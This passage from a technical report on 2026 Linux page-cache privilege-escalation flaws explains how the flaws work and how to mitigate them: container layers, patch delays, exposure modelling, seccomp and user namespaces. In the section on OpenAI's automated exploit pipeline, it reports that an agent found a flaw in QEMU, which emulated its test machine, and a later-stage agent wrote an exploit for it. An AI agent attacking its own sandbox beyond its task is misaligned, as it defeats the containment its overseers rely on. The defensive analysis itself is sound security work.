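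After this repair, AF_ALG could still work directly on cached pages, as long as it only read them. A later patch, *Remove zero-copy support from skcipher and aead*, removes that ability for the two main types of encryption request, so the kernel now makes a private copy of the data before it starts. Existing programs still work, though slightly more slowly, and the patch's developer verified that the change would have prevented Copy Fail. Levin (2026), who helps maintain the long-term kernels, accepted it for version 6.1 on 19 July 2026, restoring protection that this version had previously had by accident.

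### Ancestors and successors

Copy Fail is one of several flaws that let ordinary users change files they may only read. Another, Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195), was a logic flaw in the kernel's copy-on-write (COW) code. Processes share a page of memory until one of them tries to write to it, and the kernel then gives that process a private copy. An attacker who got the timing right could make the write land on the shared page instead. This often took many attempts and sometimes crashed the machine.

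Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), a flaw in the kernel's code for pipes, could be exploited without such a race. Pipes carry data from one program to another and can hold references to cached pages. An error in the status flags caused the kernel to treat a referenced page as writable. The flaw affected only kernels from version 5.8 onwards, a far shorter range than Copy Fail's.

The flaws that followed Copy Fail in 2026 reached the page cache through networking code:

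| Flaw | CVE number | Public since | Where the kernel went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | CVE-2026-31431 | 29 April | Decrypting data for an ordinary program |
| Dirty Frag | CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500 | 7 May | Decrypting packets in IPsec and in RxRPC, a protocol for network file systems |
| Fragnesia | CVE-2026-46300 | 13 May | Merging pieces of packets before IPsec decrypts them |
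| DirtyClone | CVE-2026-43503 | 23 May; full analysis on 25 June | Copying packets before IPsec decrypts them |
| pedit COW | CVE-2026-46331 | June | Traffic control, which can edit packets |

Hyunwoo Kim, who found Dirty Frag, described it as an extension of the same bug class as Copy Fail. When a program sends a file over the network, it can have the kernel attach the file's cached page to the packet instead of copying it. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, both of Dirty Frag's flaws arise when the kernel code on the receiving side decrypts such a packet in place. The decrypted output then overwrites the file's cached page. As with Copy Fail, a copy that developers left out for speed would have prevented the damage.

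Each flaw works on some systems where the other doesn't. The IPsec flaw dates from January 2017 and exists on most distributions, but the attacker must be able to create a user namespace, a Linux feature that gives a process root-like rights within its own limited view of the system. The RxRPC flaw dates from June 2023 and doesn't require a user namespace. Most distributions don't include RxRPC, but Ubuntu, which sometimes restricts user namespaces, loads it by default. With both flaws, Kim could become root on every major distribution tested. Turning off the module at fault in Copy Fail didn't stop Dirty Frag, which doesn't use that module.

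Developers fixed the IPsec flaw by making the kernel flag packets that contain shared pages. If a packet has the flag, IPsec copies the data before decrypting it. This works only if all code that handles the packet before it reaches IPsec preserves the flag.

Fragnesia arose because the kernel could lose the flag when merging pieces of packets. IPsec then decrypted a file's cached page as before. Help Net Security's *Fragnesia* credits William Bowling of the security company Zellic with finding the flaw.

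Accounts differ on which kernels Fragnesia affects. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fragnesia Flaw Hands Linux Local Users Root Access* lists all kernels released before 13 May. In a more specific analysis, which Solar Designer (2026) forwarded to the oss-security mailing list, Kim wrote that the Dirty Frag patch of 5 May had accidentally activated the flaw, so it had been usable for only about nine days. The difference matters little to administrators, since kernels without that patch were vulnerable to Dirty Frag itself.

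Solar Designer warned that testing a machine with the published Fragnesia exploit can look like a failure, because the command line it opens is root only inside a namespace. The altered program nevertheless stays in the page cache and gives real root to anyone who runs it outside the namespace. An administrator who sees no effect may therefore leave a working back door behind.

DirtyClone followed the same pattern, as the kernel duplicated a packet without its warning flag. Kim had already written on 13 May that the proposed Fragnesia patch missed other paths, and had named the copying function at fault in DirtyClone. Kim reported a broader set of these paths on 16 May. Tsalolikhin and Peles, of the software company JFrog, found the copying flaw independently and reported it three days later. Developers merged a fix for the whole set on 21 May. Tsalolikhin and Peles published their analysis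 in June after writing a working exploit. They advise administrators to confirm that a kernel has the fixes for all four CVE numbers from Dirty Frag to DirtyClone.

The other June flaw, pedit COW, is in the part of the kernel that controls network traffic. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* describes it as similar to Copy Fail and exploitable without winning a race condition. It affected Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 to 10 and, as of 25 June, Ubuntu releases from 18.04 to 26.04.

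The two kinds of repair don't offer the same assurance. The warning flag keeps networking fast, but developers have to find every function that might lose it, and they missed some twice within three weeks. AF_ALG's private copy removes the shared page from the operation, so there is no flag to lose, but it makes every request somewhat slower. That was easy to accept for an interface that few programs used in this way, but it would be harder for all network traffic.

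### Containers that share cached files

A container image consists of layers. A lower layer may hold the basic files of a Linux distribution, the next a programming language, and the top one the application. Many images share lower layers, and a host normally stores each layer once, however many containers use it.

The containers can read these lower layers but not change them. If a program in a container edits a file from a shared layer, the storage system first makes a copy that only that container sees. The other containers keep using the original and share its pages in the host's page cache, because the cache is organized by file, not by container.

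Copy Fail bypasses this arrangement. The storage system makes a private copy when a program opens a file for writing, but this attack changes the shared page without opening the file for writing. Docker (2026) confirmed that the host and every other container using the same file can see the altered page, even when the file comes from a shared image layer.

Xint Code demonstrated the effect with two containers on one machine. An attacker controlled the first, which ran a standard Python image. The second was a hardened payments service built on the same image. The two had different names and no connection to each other. By altering a cached Python file from within the first container, Xint Code could make the second run the attacker's code the next time it loaded that file.

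The attacker didn't need root on the host for this. The altered code ran inside the payments service with that service's rights, which would be enough to read its data and use its credentials. Container settings that block escalation to root therefore offer less protection than is often assumed. When dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) tested Copy Fail in a container without root rights on the host, the kernel refused the escalation to root. But the exploit alters the page before it tries to become root, so if the container's settings allow the write, other containers may still read the altered page.

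The attack works only if both containers are on the same host and share the layer in question, and the victim reads the altered file while it is still in the cache. These conditions will often hold by chance, because so many images build on the same few versions of Debian or Python. An attacker may also be able to arrange them. Xint Code points out that in Kubernetes, someone with permission to create pods can choose an image with the same base as the victim's and request the same node. Operators often give this permission to CI systems and build agents, which need it for their work.

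CI runners and agent services are especially exposed because they tend to start every job or session from the same image. If a runner executes each job in a new container and then deletes the container, the job's private files are removed. But the altered page belongs to the shared layer, so it may still be in the cache when the next job starts. A pull request to a minor project could therefore affect a release job that begins ten minutes later, even though the two never shared a container or a credential.

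An attacker can also use Copy Fail to get from a container to the host. Containers sometimes have read-only access to programs that the host runs as root, and both read them from the same page cache. In one case, developers had given containers a private copy of such a program to fix an escape from 2019, but later went back to a shared file to save memory. Xint Code used Copy Fail to alter the shared file and got a root shell on a node of Amazon's Kubernetes service.

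Sharing the cache also lets a program in one container learn about activity in another, even without a kernel flaw. The program times a read of part of a file. If the read is fast, the page was already in memory, so another container has probably used it recently. Abudraham and colleagues used this method on a WordPress website's database files and could tell several user and administrator actions apart. The method reveals only broad patterns of activity and changes nothing in the victim's container. However, the fix for Copy Fail does not prevent it, because the kernel is sharing the pages as intended.

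## How fast flaws are found and hosts are patched

Xint Code's AI scanner found Copy Fail after the flaw had been in the kernel for nearly nine years. The scan took about an hour and needed one prompt, according to Bugcrowd. Usually, only one or two flaws of this kind used to affect several distributions each year, according to Igor Seletskiy, chief executive of the server-software company CloudLinux, who is quoted in *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

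By autumn 2026, an operator could no longer realistically treat each flaw as an emergency, dropping other work to restart every machine, as they could with one or two flaws a year.

### A larger supply of flaws

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes using OpenAI's o3 model, without agent software or tools, to find a previously unknown flaw in ksmbd, the kernel's file-sharing server. Heelan was already auditing ksmbd and using the results to test o3, so a person had chosen the code to search.

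Models could find flaws before they could turn them into working exploits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded at the second step. The later Claude Mythos Preview wrote root exploits for Linux by itself, and Anthropic says some of them relied on subtle race conditions and on working out the kernel's randomised addresses.

The number of CVEs per kernel release has risen quickly, according to figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, reported by TechSpot (2026). It averaged about 500 from version 6.9 to 6.19, rose to around 1,000 from 7.0 and passed 1,500 with 7.2. It could exceed 2,000 with 7.3. AI tools found most of the recent CVEs. In 2026 maintainers received five to ten security reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier.

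These counts overstate the growth in ways to become root. The kernel project has assigned its own CVE numbers since 2024, and it gives one to almost any fix that might affect security. Most of the entries are low-priority or concern obsolete drivers, according to TechSpot. However, this policy doesn't explain the rise, because the project adopted it before releasing version 6.9.

Disclosures across all software show a similar trend, rising from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's threat-intelligence group in The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). High-risk disclosures rose faster, from 131 to 350.

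### OpenAI's search of October 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.5-Cyber model had produced 24 LPE exploits. In mid-October it ran a newer, unreleased model in an automated pipeline and obtained 948. The pipeline had five stages:

1. **Discovery.** Scout agents looked for parts of the kernel that matter for security and that an ordinary user can reach. They narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the code, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). Analyst agents then read this code and produced 2,308 candidate flaws.
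2. **Validation.** Other agents tried to trigger each candidate in an isolated virtual machine and kept the evidence. They reproduced 1,724 of them within 30 hours.
3. **Exploitation.** Agents tried to turn each reproduced flaw into an attack. They wrote 948 exploits that gave an ordinary user root and 291 that leaked information from the kernel.
4. **Patching.** Agents wrote a candidate fix for each flaw.
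5. **Human review.** Security researchers checked the exploit, the fix and the proposed severity before reporting a flaw to the kernel's maintainers.

Validation matters because a model can describe a convincing flaw that doesn't exist. About a quarter of the candidates failed validation. Of the flaws that agents reproduced, 55% led to root access.

The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or $1,279 per LPE exploit by OpenAI's calculation. That figure includes all the failed candidates but not the researchers' time or the work of building the pipeline. According to OpenNET, the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this type. A contest prize isn't the same as a production cost, but the gap is wide enough that money would no longer stop many attackers who had a similar model.

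OpenAI says the agents also devised at least ten new exploitation techniques. Five are "data-only", meaning the attacker changes the kernel's data without diverting its execution to other code. Checks on where the kernel may jump don't stop these attacks.

One agent's attempts to exploit a kernel flaw kept crashing the test machine, and the agent traced the crashes to a fault in QEMU, the program that emulated the machine. It included the fault in its report, and an agent at the next stage wrote an exploit for QEMU.

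### Where the 948 exploits work

OpenAI tested its exploits on a widely used Linux distribution with common kernel defences enabled, including randomised addresses and checks that stop the kernel from running or reading an ordinary program's memory by mistake. This setup is reasonably close to a shared development server or an unsandboxed self-hosted runner.

Far fewer of the exploits worked on a hardened system. In Google's kernelCTF contest, entrants attack a Linux system with extra defences and a reduced attack surface. According to OpenNET, only 21 of the LPE exploits (about 2% of the 948) worked on that system, along with 25 of the information leaks.

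The 2% probably underestimates the share of the flaws an attacker could use on such a system. An exploit may fail because the faulty code is absent, which makes the host safe from that flaw. It may also fail because the extra defences block a technique it depends on, and then a different exploit for the same flaw might succeed. kernelCTF's configuration also doesn't match any particular agent sandbox. A sandbox that allows fewer system calls could block more of the 948, and a loosely configured container could block almost none.

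Even 21 is a large number for a single run, given that entrants worldwide had demonstrated 26 LPE exploits at kernelCTF during 2026.

Nobody outside OpenAI and the kernel teams can easily tell how many of the 948 flaws attackers already knew about. The total doesn't show how many affect the older kernels that many companies run, or how many need a module that a given server never loads.

### How maintainers responded

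OpenAI's agents generated a patch for each of the 948 flaws, but a patch doesn't protect a host until a maintainer accepts it and the host runs a kernel that contains it. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, therefore overstates the result by writing that the system "found and fixed" the flaws. OpenAI says maintainers are moving quickly to patch them.

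The maintainers were struggling with AI-generated reports well before October. In May Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, called the private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". By autumn maintainers were "completely overwhelmed", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. The October search was part of a programme that OpenAI built with the security company Trail of Bits. OpenAI's announcement of the programme, *Patch the Planet* (2026), acknowledges the maintainers' problem and promises that engineers will review findings first.

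Maintainers also reduced the amount of code they have to defend by removing a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an obsolete telephone technology. The removed code had contained dozens of the flaws.

They also changed how people must report flaws. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, describes the rules Torvalds merged for version 7.4. New reporters must send one report and wait for someone to confirm it is in good shape before sending more. They must answer questions within seven days or the maintainers will probably drop the report. Seven days is also the usual limit for keeping a flaw private.

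Reporters must treat flaws found with AI help as public from the start, because several researchers tend to find the same flaw within a day and others may already be writing an exploit. The reporter posts the fix to the public mailing list without describing how to exploit the flaw, and sends the program that triggers the flaw only to the maintainers.

Posting a fix publicly gets it automated tests and wider review, which a privately shared fix would miss. It also lets attackers see the fix before any distribution has shipped it.

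### From a fix to a restarted host

A kernel fix goes through several steps before it protects a runner. A developer posts it, a maintainer merges it into the main version of Linux, and other maintainers copy it into the older versions they still support. Each distribution then builds and tests a package, which the operator installs. The machine keeps running the old kernel until it restarts, so a dashboard that lists installed packages can show a machine as patched while it is still vulnerable.

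For Copy Fail, developers merged the fix on 1 April 2026, and Xint Code published the flaw and an exploit on 29 April. Four weeks should have been enough for distributions to prepare, but Xint Code's parent company, Theori, had apparently reported the flaw only to the kernel developers. The fix was one of a great many, and distributors couldn't tell from its CVE number that it deserved priority. Many operators learned of the flaw and a reliable exploit on the same day, before they had a patched package to install.

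Dirty Frag's disclosure had the coordination that Copy Fail's lacked, but the flaws still became public early. Hyunwoo Kim reported them privately, and the parties agreed on an embargo, a period of secrecy, until 12 May. The patch for the IPsec flaw is dated 5 May. *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, from iTnews, reports that "an unrelated third-party" broke the embargo on 7 May. InfoQ reports that the maintainers of the private list where distributions coordinate then asked Kim to publish at once, although the flaws had no CVE numbers yet. The fix for the RxRPC flaw followed on 10 May.

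SiCk (2026), the person behind one of the early exploits, disputes that there was a leak. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk wrote that the exploit came from reading the public fix in the kernel's networking code. This account covers only that exploit, so someone else may also have leaked the report. But if SiCk's account is right, the embargo was unlikely to last until 12 May, because the developers had already published the information an attacker needed.

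Attackers have long compared old and new versions of a program to find the flaw a patch fixes. The changed lines point to the faulty code, even if the patch description is worded to avoid revealing it. A model that can search millions of lines and write an exploit for $1,279 presumably needs less time and money when a patch shows where the flaw is. Operators should therefore measure patching delays from the day a fix becomes public, even if no exploit has appeared.

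Fikar's *Aktualizace jádra Debianu Trixie opravuje 68 bezpečnostních zranitelností* reports that Debian released a kernel update around the start of August 2026 that repaired 68 flaws, most of them privilege escalations. The update of 29 September listed 1,313. Pixel Magazine's *Debian 13 soma 1.313 falhas no kernel e obriga a atualizar já* (2026) notes that some of these entries concern older kernels, so not all were new flaws in that release. No administrator can assess 1,313 entries one by one, so the practical choice is to install every kernel update promptly, without first deciding whether it matters.

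Waiting for a government notice adds further delay. Debian published another kernel update on 8 November, and the French government's notice about it, CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans le noyau Linux de Debian* (2026), appeared five days later.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and federal civilian agencies must fix them by a deadline. A November 2021 directive set the default deadline at two weeks for flaws with CVE numbers from 2021 or later and six months for older ones, though CISA can set a different date. CISA listed Copy Fail on 1 May and gave agencies until 15 May, 16 days after the exploit became public.

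That deadline suits a large organisation with many kinds of machines, but it is too long for a runner that accepts strangers' code. CISA also sets the deadline only once it has evidence of an attack. It listed Dirty Pipe on 25 April 2022 and set a deadline of 16 May, ten weeks after the flaw was published.

### Closing the gap before a restart

Restarting a shared host interrupts everyone's work, so operators look for ways to protect it before then. The quickest is often to disable the faulty code. Much of Linux comes as modules, which the kernel loads when a program needs them, and an administrator can block a particular module from loading.

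This worked well against Copy Fail on systems that had the faulty code in a module. Few programs use AF_ALG, the interface involved. Exceptions include iwd, which manages wireless connections, and the disk-encryption tool cryptsetup in some unusual settings. A typical CI runner uses neither. Bugcrowd advised operators whose untrusted jobs could reach the interface to patch within 24 hours, or to block the module and the related system calls immediately. Those who had already blocked it could patch on their normal schedule after checking that the block worked.

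Disabling a module protects only against flaws in that module, so disabling the one behind Copy Fail did nothing against Dirty Frag a week later. It also has no effect when a distribution builds the faulty code directly into the kernel, a problem Red Hat's customers faced with Copy Fail. And some code is too useful to disable. An operator can do without an obscure encryption interface, but not without the kernel's handling of locks or files.

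Live patching fixes the kernel while it runs, so running jobs continue. The administrator loads a small module containing a corrected version of the faulty function, and the kernel redirects calls from the old function to the new one. Canonical, Red Hat, SUSE and CloudLinux all offer such patches for some of their customers' kernels.

A supplier has to write and test each live patch for each kernel version it supports, which takes time and leaves some versions out. Live patching suits small changes to a function. It is much harder when a fix changes how the kernel arranges its data, because data already in memory still has the old arrangement. A live patch also doesn't undo an earlier attack. If someone used Copy Fail before the patch, the altered file may still be in the page cache, which a restart would at least clear.

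In a cluster, operators can replace machines instead of patching them in place. They build a machine image with the fixed kernel, start new nodes from it and stop sending jobs to the old ones. They shut down each old node when its last job ends. If CI jobs take ten minutes, an operator could replace a whole cluster in an afternoon. A training run or a long agent session may keep an old node running for days, and the operator then has to choose between losing the work and leaving the node unpatched.

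Whether a new runner is patched also depends on how recently its image was rebuilt. Some operators create a new runner for every job but rebuild the image only once a month, so each runner may start with a kernel that is weeks out of date.

### How much of the time a host is exposed

The exposure window is the time from when an exploit for a flaw becomes available until a given host is protected against it. A simple model combines the length of this window with the number of flaws.

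Suppose that usable flaws arrive independently of one another at an average rate of r per year, and that each stays open on the host for w years. At any moment the host is exposed if at least one flaw arrived during the previous w years. The expected number of arrivals in that period is r × w. If arrivals are independent and the rate is steady, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of no arrivals at all is:

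P(no open flaw) = e^(−rw)

The host is exposed for the rest of the time:

Exposed share = 1 − e^(−rw)

For 12 usable flaws a year and a window of seven days, w is 7/365 and rw is 0.230. The exposed share is 1 − e^(−0.230), or about 21%, which is 75 days a year. This is less than the 84 days in twelve separate seven-day windows because some windows overlap. If the operator protects the host within one day, the share falls to about 3%.

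| Usable flaws per year | Open for 1 day | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 4% | 7% | 15% |
| 12 | 3% | 21% | 37% | 63% |
| 50 | 13% | 62% | 85% | 98% |

The top row uses the higher of Seletskiy's two figures for a normal year. At that rate, a host restarted once a month was exposed 15% of the time, which many organisations could accept on a server without untrusted users. At 12 flaws a year, monthly restarts leave the host exposed most of the time.

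Twelve is an illustrative assumption. Between 29 April and the end of June 2026, researchers published five named attacks on the page cache alone, a pace of about 30 a year. Some did not work on every system, and nobody knows whether that pace is typical.

Those five also cast doubt on the assumption that flaws are found independently. Fragnesia and DirtyClone followed from the repair of Dirty Frag, and one discovery led researchers to look for others nearby. When flaws come in clusters, their windows overlap more, so the same number per year exposes the host for less total time. But several urgent updates in a month may delay an operator's patching and lengthen each window.

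The model uses the same length, w, for every window. If the lengths vary independently of when flaws arrive, the formula still holds with w as the average length. One forgotten machine or postponed restart can raise that average considerably.

Undisclosed flaws are a more serious omission. The calculation above counts exposure only from when an exploit becomes public, but an attacker may have found the flaw earlier and kept it secret. No patching routine shortens that earlier period. Suppose that, besides the 12 public flaws, attackers privately discover one flaw a year and use it for six months before anyone fixes it. This adds 0.5 to rw, so a host with a seven-day routine is exposed 52% of the time instead of 21%. Patching within a day reduces this only to 41%.

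These percentages measure how often someone with an account and the right exploit could become root, not how often this happens. The gap between the two rates is smallest on a runner that accepts code from anyone.

An operator can also lower r by keeping untrusted code away from most of the kernel. If only 2% of flaws were usable from inside a sandbox, as in OpenAI's kernelCTF test, 12 a year would fall to about one every four years. A seven-day window would then expose the host for roughly 0.5% of the time. The exact percentage may not hold for another sandbox, but the comparison shows why isolation can reduce exposure more than faster patching alone.

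### Whether the flaws will run out

Some people expect AI to exhaust the kernel's flaws because the kernel contains a finite amount of code. Many of the flaws now being found are old (Copy Fail dates from 2017 and GhostLock from 2011), so researchers are partly clearing a backlog that built up while searching was expensive. OpenAI's scouts concentrated on the 7% of the code that seemed most useful to an attacker. If maintainers fix what the agents found there, the next search of the same code should find less and cost more per exploit. Defenders can also search new code this way before releasing it.

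Duplicate reports offer some evidence that the pool of flaws is fairly small. Kernel maintainers now expect several researchers to find the same AI-discovered flaw within a day. Biologists estimate fish populations from a similar overlap, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in the next. If two teams each find 100 flaws independently and 50 are the same, the total is probably around 200, but if only one is the same, it is nearer 10,000.

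This works only if the catches are independent, and they probably aren't. Researchers who use similar models with similar prompts will tend to find the same flaws, so their agreement shows that they are running out of flaws those models can find. A stronger model may find flaws that all of them missed, and OpenAI reports that stronger models do find more. Its own total rose from 24 to 948 in about four months, although the better model doesn't explain the whole increase, because the October pipeline was also a larger effort.

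Developers also introduce new flaws as they add code to each release, and a patch can itself create or activate a flaw, as the Dirty Frag patch did with Fragnesia. The kernel has around 40 million lines, so the October search left most of the code unread. Much of that code drives rare hardware or is out of an ordinary user's reach, but harmless code can become dangerous when developers later connect it to something else, as happened with Copy Fail.

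CVE counts would be expected to level off if the backlog were nearly empty, and by autumn 2026 they had not. Operators should plan for a high rate of usable flaws for the next year or two. The rate could fall later if models become good enough to keep new flaws from entering the kernel faster than old ones are found, but the evidence so far doesn't settle whether they will. A lower discovery rate would help only operators who update, because a runner with a kernel from early 2026 keeps all the flaws that researchers have since found in it, and attackers can read the fixes to learn about them.

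## Containers, user namespaces and system-call filters

Docker and similar programs build a container by combining several Linux kernel features, and an operator can turn most of these on or off separately. Two containers on the same host may therefore expose very different amounts of kernel code to the processes inside them.

### What each feature checks

| Feature | What the kernel checks | When | Effect on the attack surface |
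|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Which files, processes, network devices and user IDs exist for this process | When the process refers to one of them | Removes almost nothing; user namespaces can add to it |
| Control groups | How much memory and processor time a group of processes has used | When the group asks for more | Removes nothing |
| Capabilities | Whether the process holds the particular right that a privileged operation needs | When the operation reaches the check | Removes the code behind the check |
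| Seccomp filter | The system call's number and its numerical arguments | Before the system call runs | Removes the code behind every refused call |
| AppArmor and SELinux | Whether the administrator's policy lets this program use this file, socket or other object | During the system call, before the kernel opens or creates the object | Removes some code, such as that for a type of socket; for files, mostly limits access |
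| Landlock | Whether a file, network port or other process is within limits the program accepted earlier | During the system call | Mostly limits access |

AppArmor and SELinux are access-control modules that enforce an administrator's rules in addition to ordinary file permissions. Ubuntu and Debian use AppArmor, while Fedora and Red Hat use SELinux. Landlock is another such module, but an ordinary program can use it to restrict itself and cannot lift the restrictions afterwards.

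Namespaces and control groups do little against a kernel flaw. A job with its own view of the file system still sends its encryption requests to the host's kernel, and a memory limit doesn't change which code handles them. Control groups can also fail to limit resource use. The survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) describes a study in which containers moved processes out of their control groups, exceeded their limits by up to 200 times and cut the performance of neighbouring containers by 95%. It also reports that capabilities, seccomp and access-control modules prevent privilege escalation better than the features that give a container its separate view.

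Capabilities divide root's power into about forty separate rights, such as configuring the network, so a process can be root and still lack most of them. dragonsreach.it gives the example of OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, where operators often let build containers switch to user ID 0. This is the host's own root ID, but the process can do little to the host because the container started without most capabilities.

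A container doesn't necessarily have an active system-call filter. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) examined five products for running AI-generated code, all with their default settings. They found no seccomp filter on the container process of one product, Daytona, which uses ordinary containers. Of 14 kernel features associated with earlier escalations and escapes, 11 were reachable from inside the container. Those 11 may not be exploitable, since the kernel may have fixes for all their known flaws, but the container will be exposed to the next flaw in any of them.

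Docker by default applies a seccomp filter that disables around 44 system calls. Kubernetes starts a pod without one unless the pod's or node's settings enable it.

### Refusing one type of socket

Copy Fail needs an AF_ALG socket, which programs use to send encryption requests to the kernel. Emily (2026) showed in an 8 May message to a security mailing list how a seccomp filter can block these sockets without blocking other types.

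The filter checks each request for a new socket or a connected pair of sockets. If the first argument, the address family, is 38 (AF_ALG), the kernel returns error 97, which means the address family isn't supported, and the encryption interface never runs. The filter allows all other address families.

The comparison takes only a few machine instructions, and a blocked program gets the same error it would get on a kernel built without AF_ALG. Many programs then do the encryption themselves, but the few that depend on the interface stop working.

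The larger problem is an older system call, socketcall, which 32-bit programs use for all kinds of socket operations. The program puts the socket type in a list in its memory and passes the kernel the list's address. A seccomp filter can read the address but not the list, so it must either block socketcall entirely or allow it for every type of socket.

Docker encountered this problem nine years before Copy Fail. In January 2017, its developers merged *Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile* into Moby, the open-source project behind Docker. The change allowed five common socket families, including those for internet and local connections, and blocked the rest because developers were less likely to have audited them. That list would have excluded AF_ALG. The developers later withdrew the change because a program could bypass it with the socketcall system call, as Cormack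 explained in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*.

Docker's release notes record how it dealt with the same problem in 2026:

- **Version 29.4.2 (1 May)** refused AF_ALG sockets and all use of socketcall. This blocked Copy Fail but cut off the network for many 32-bit programs, including the game-server tool SteamCMD and some Windows programs running under Wine.
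- **Version 29.4.3 (6 May)** allowed socketcall again and added AppArmor and SELinux rules against AF_ALG. These modules check when the kernel is about to create the socket, so they catch both routes. The seccomp rule for direct requests stayed.
- **Version 29.10.0 (16 November)** blocked obsolete socket types in both the seccomp and AppArmor profiles, nearly ten years after the first attempt.

The May fix depends on the host's configuration. Its SELinux rule works only if the operator has enabled SELinux support in Docker, which is off by default. On a host without an active access-control module, version 29.4.3 leaves the socketcall route open. Docker's article on Copy Fail says profiles before 29.4.3 allowed AF_ALG sockets, but the release notes show 29.4.2 already blocked them.

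Installing the new version required restarting Docker but not the host, so it was a useful stopgap on distributions that had no fixed kernel yet. A running process keeps the filter it started with, so operators also had to replace any containers that had kept running.

A filter also protects only the containers it is applied to. In June 2026 Docker fixed a flaw that let a crafted build request turn off seccomp and AppArmor for a build container without the user's permission. The flaw matters on CI runners that build images from outsiders' code.

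### Why the filter did not stop Dirty Frag

Blocking AF_ALG doesn't stop Dirty Frag, which uses networking code instead. Exploiting its IPsec flaw requires the capability to configure a network. A process may already have that capability, and an ordinary process can get it by creating a user namespace. Dropping all capabilities and refusing new user namespaces blocks both routes, according to an entry hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-security centre. These settings don't stop attacks through Dirty Frag's RxRPC flaw, which need no namespace.

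| Setting | Copy Fail | Dirty Frag: IPsec flaw | Dirty Frag: RxRPC flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp rule against AF_ALG | Blocked, if the filter also refuses socketcall | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| AppArmor or SELinux rule against AF_ALG | Blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| No capabilities and no new user namespaces | Not blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Ubuntu's AppArmor restriction on user namespaces | Not blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |

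The last row follows a comparison by cyb3r-w0lf, who concluded that an attacker on Ubuntu could still become root through RxRPC.

Edera's *Dirty Frag* seems to contradict the third row. Edera, which sells a hypervisor for containers, writes that a pod with "default seccomp" on Amazon's Kubernetes service was exposed to all of Dirty Frag. The likely explanation is that Kubernetes applies no filter by default, whereas CIRCL's entry refers to the filter that container software supplies on request. An operator who reads "default seccomp" in a product description should check which one it means.

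A stricter filter could allow only the system calls and socket types that a job needs, which would block access to other kernel code, including code with undiscovered flaws. This is practical for a program that does the same thing every day. A coding agent may compile a program, start a database and run a web browser in one session, so its operator can't easily predict which calls it will need. Even a very short list of allowed calls has to include those for files, memory and locks, so it wouldn't block GhostLock.

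### Copy Fail in a rootless container

An ordinary user can start a rootless container without help from root. A user namespace maps user IDs so that a process that runs as root inside the container is an ordinary user outside it.

GNOME, which makes a widely used Linux desktop, runs its GitLab CI jobs this way with Podman, an alternative to Docker. In May 2026 dragonsreach.it tested Copy Fail on a similar setup, a Fedora 43 virtual machine with a vulnerable 6.17.1 kernel and a dedicated podman account. The tester disabled the container's seccomp filter and added a capability to trace the exploit, so the result shows the effect of the user namespace without Docker-style filtering.

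The exploit worked inside the container. It altered the cached copy of a program that runs as root, and running that program opened a root shell. But the kernel's user ID map showed that root in the container was user 1000 on the host, the podman account, and the host's process list showed the container's processes running under that account. The attacker therefore had no more rights over the host's files than that account.

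This protection held because Copy Fail leaves the kernel's own records intact, so the kernel ran the altered program as root only within that namespace. An exploit that takes over the kernel can rewrite those records and leave the namespace. iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?* explains that user namespaces help when an operator has misconfigured a container or the container software has a flaw, but that a kernel exploit usually gives the attacker root on the host, however few rights the container had.

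The day after publishing the test, its author added that other jobs sharing an image layer could still run the altered program. The author thought, however, that an attacker would need to know which images the host uses and which privileged programs other jobs start. An attacker may need to know less than that, since Xint Code's attack on a neighbouring container needed only an ordinary Python file.

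This design runs every job under one account, as GitLab's shell executor does, so an attacker who escapes to that account can probably interfere with other jobs without becoming root. GNOME's administrators are looking into running each job in a separate virtual machine.

### The dispute over user namespaces

Kubernetes made user namespaces generally available in April 2026, ten years after developers first proposed them. Kubernetes (2026) explains that without a user namespace, root in a container has the same user ID as root on the host, so a process that escapes through a badly configured shared directory has root's rights there. A user namespace leaves the escaped process with no special rights on the host.

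The delay was long because files in attached storage belong to particular user IDs, and Kubernetes at first had to change the owner of every file before a container could use the storage. Newer kernels translate the IDs when they attach the storage, so the time this takes doesn't depend on the number of files.

User namespaces also let operators give a container some administrative rights over its own resources. For example, a container can configure its own network but not the host's. Kubernetes presents this as a benefit because such work previously needed a fully privileged container.

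Edera's *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* objects that although the rights a process gains in a user namespace apply only inside it, the kernel code that carries out the process's requests has full power over the machine. A process that may configure its own firewall can send requests to nf_tables, the kernel's firewall code, which Edera says is 300,000 lines long. The kernel would refuse an ordinary process outside such a namespace before most of that code ran.

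Edera tested 40 kernel operations from an unprivileged container on a 6.18 kernel. A process in the container could reach 8 of them at first and 27 after creating a user namespace. Edera reports 21 new operations, a 262% increase, but its totals differ by 19. The process could also create, or at least reach the code for, 20 types of virtual network device, and its requests caused the kernel to load more than 15 modules.

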